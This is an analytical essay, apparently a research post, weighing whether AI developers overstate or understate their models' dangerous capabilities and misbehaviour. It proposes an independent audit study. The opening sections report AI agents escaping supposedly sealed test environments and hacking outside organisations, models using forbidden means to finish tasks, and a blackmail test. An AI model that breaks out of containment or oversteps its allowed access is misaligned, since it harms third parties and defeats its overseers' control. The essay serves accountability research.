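Anthropic's is the clearest case of understatement. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July, Anthropic searched more than 141,000 of its own test runs for signs that a model had reached the internet from a supposedly sealed environment. It might not have done so without OpenAI's disclosure. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that the search found three break-ins, the earliest in April. Two of the affected organisations said they had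 noticed nothing. For up to three months, anything Anthropic published about how its models behaved left out incidents recorded in its own logs.

OpenAI's account grew in stages. It disclosed the Hugging Face attack on July 21. Nine days later, *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the agent had also accessed four other services. In September, *OpenAI agents hacked a software service before the Hugging Face incident* (Moon, 2026) reported an earlier attack, in May. Brinsa adds that OpenAI first treated the July attack mainly as a security breach and only later as part of a wider pattern of models using forbidden means to finish hard tasks.

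Four advocacy groups are now suing five developers in California. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, they allege that OpenAI didn't discover the July attack until days later. They also quote the companies' warnings about catastrophe and call them correct. If the allegations are true, developers failed to notice what their current models were doing while publicly worrying about later ones.

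Outsiders can overstate these incidents too. Brinsa cites an Axios report that companies and researchers were reviewing tens of thousands of episodes in which models escaped restrictions or tried to. Many of these attempts failed, some came from tests designed to provoke them, and most are not known to have hurt anyone. A company that ran 500,000 tests and saw some misbehaviour in 2% of them would log 10,000 episodes. The three break-ins that Anthropic found amount to about one in 47,000 runs, though its search may have missed some.

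### Alarms that went too far

The evidence for overstatement comes mostly from the cases that outsiders examined closely. OpenAI wrongly implied in 2019 that serious misuse of GPT-2 was near. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview's findings without a false-alarm rate, and software maintainers later judged many of the findings less severe than the company had said. In 2025, Anthropic also had to correct an inflated figure in a post about the espionage campaign a day after publishing it.

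In these cases the model could usually do roughly what the developer described, but the developer exaggerated how soon the harm would come, how serious it was, or how much the model had done. Understatement has mostly come from weak tests and incomplete searches. One announcement can therefore both report too low a score, because the testers stopped early, and exaggerate the harm that might follow.

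A few developers have also overstated how capable their models are. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, recalls that Meta denied boosting the scores of its Llama 4 model in 2025, but that Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later admitted the company had "fudged" them. Asterisk describes an older case with no sign of deceit. Google's announcement of PaLM made the model look stronger than it was for most uses, partly because PaLM often did worse with a prompting technique that helps most models.

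### How the balance changes with the setting

Launch posts tend to report high numbers. OpenAI's post for Astra gave a score of 99.99% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well a model handles unfamiliar puzzles. The foundation that runs the test confirmed 99.9% with an especially powerful set of tools, but measured 63% with the standard set. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the system card, where a reader would look for such details, gave almost none about another score in the post, not even the number of questions.

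OpenAI also changed several scores in the post within hours. Some changes made Astra look better, but others raised Anthropic's scores. OpenAI raised the score of its older model GPT-5.6 Sol on an internal hacking test from 5.5% to 11.5%, then considered changing it back because the higher score came from a setting that customers couldn't buy. The 5.5% score is the right one for customers, but reporting only that score would understate how dangerous the model can be at full strength.

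Developers have an incentive to overstate skill and understate misbehaviour, since customers pay for skill and dislike disobedience. The late discoveries of 2026 fit this pattern, but Anthropic's blackmail test doesn't, because Anthropic publicised the result although it made Claude look untrustworthy. Developers may understate misbehaviour simply because it is harder to find. A company can run a skill test whenever it likes, but to count unexpected behaviour it has to search logs for things nobody asked the model to do.

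In biology, written tests have tended to make models look more useful to an attacker than laboratory work does. AI Lab Watch complained in 2025 that OpenAI put its o3 model just short of the danger threshold although the model had matched or beaten experts on three of four tests. The later laboratory trial, in which novices with AI did no better than novices without it, makes OpenAI's judgement look more reasonable, though the trial was too small to settle the matter. In cybersecurity, a model that succeeds on a computer has done the real task, so weak testing is a bigger worry. Exaggeration in that field has mainly concerned how serious the software flaws are.

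Results near a threshold that would be burdensome to cross deserve the most suspicion. AI Lab Watch found that when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it called one biology test too easy to rule out danger. For the Claude 4 models, Anthropic reported that they were below the threshold on the same test and didn't mention its earlier view. A developer has little reason to distort a result that is far from a threshold. DeepMind's hacking scores in the same period were low enough to support its claim of safety, even though the company never said what score would have changed its mind.

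### Exaggerating power while understating risk

These differences suggest that the same company may exaggerate a model's power where this attracts customers, and understate its risk where a finding would restrict the company. Meta fits this hypothesis best. It inflated Llama 4's scores on public benchmarks, and a year earlier it had used weak tests to argue that a model wasn't dangerous in cybersecurity. Meta was giving away its models' weights at the time, and a finding of danger would have made that harder to defend. But unequal effort could also explain the pattern. A company that wants to win benchmarks will work hard on them, and may assign a junior team to tests that it hopes the model will fail.

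Anthropic did something similar on a smaller scale in August 2026. Its post about biology safeguards described the danger more strongly than its system card had, while its public risk report described the speed-up of its research slightly more mildly than the private version did. The second difference was relevant to one of the company's thresholds, but both differences were small.

Other cases count against the hypothesis. Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards although its uplift score was within the range the company considered acceptable. OpenAI rated ChatGPT Agent High without definitive evidence, gave Astra its highest danger rating and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. A company that always understated risk near a threshold would not have made these decisions. Anthropic had already prepared the safeguards for Opus 4, so it had less to lose by using them, which may partly explain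 its decision. OpenAI's decisions on Astra were more expensive, so they are harder to explain this way.

The evidence supports moderate confidence that developers' tests for dangerous capabilities have often understated what a determined user could get from a model. It is less certain that understatement is the more common error overall, but this seems more likely than not because developers make so many reassuring claims and outsiders check so few of them. Alarming claims in launch posts and speeches may well be wrong at a higher rate, though nobody has the data to calculate an error rate for either kind of claim.

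### A study that would settle more

A better study would start with a list of every claim about dangerous abilities that the main developers publish in one year, in system cards, launch posts and executives' speeches. Researchers would draw a random sample and, without knowing which company made each claim, rewrite it so that a test could contradict it. They would publish the rewritten claims and their scoring rules before any testing began. Gringras and Salahshoor registered their plan in advance and then screened 112,303 records, so the scale is manageable.

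Independent testers would then examine the same version of each model, first with the developer's settings and then with several larger budgets. The first test would show whether the developer had reported honestly, and the others would show whether it had tested the model hard enough. For biology, the testers could use harmless tasks, as the laboratory trial did. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports leave out the testers' conflicts of interest and level of access, so the study should record both.

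The sample would have to be large. If 60% of developers' errors are understatements, the researchers would need about 190 wrong claims to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that from an even split. If one claim in three is wrong, they would have to test almost 600 claims to find that many. At the same error rate, testing about 140 claims would be enough if 70% of errors were understatements.

The same data could test the hypothesis about thresholds. If stronger safeguards become compulsory at an uplift of 2.8, honest results should fall between 2.6 and 2.8 about as often as between 2.8 and 3.0. Many more results just below 2.8 than just above it would suggest that developers were adjusting their tests or stopping them early. Too few developers have published such results to check this now.

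Access is the main obstacle. The testers would need versions without safeguards, including some that the public never gets, before the developer retires the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that current outside assessments vary widely in scope, access and rigour. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI 25% for its commitment to let others repeat its tests, because the company promises to work with outsiders only when it thinks this is necessary and feasible. If developers could choose which claims to open to testing, they would probably offer the ones they were surest of, and the sample would no longer be random.
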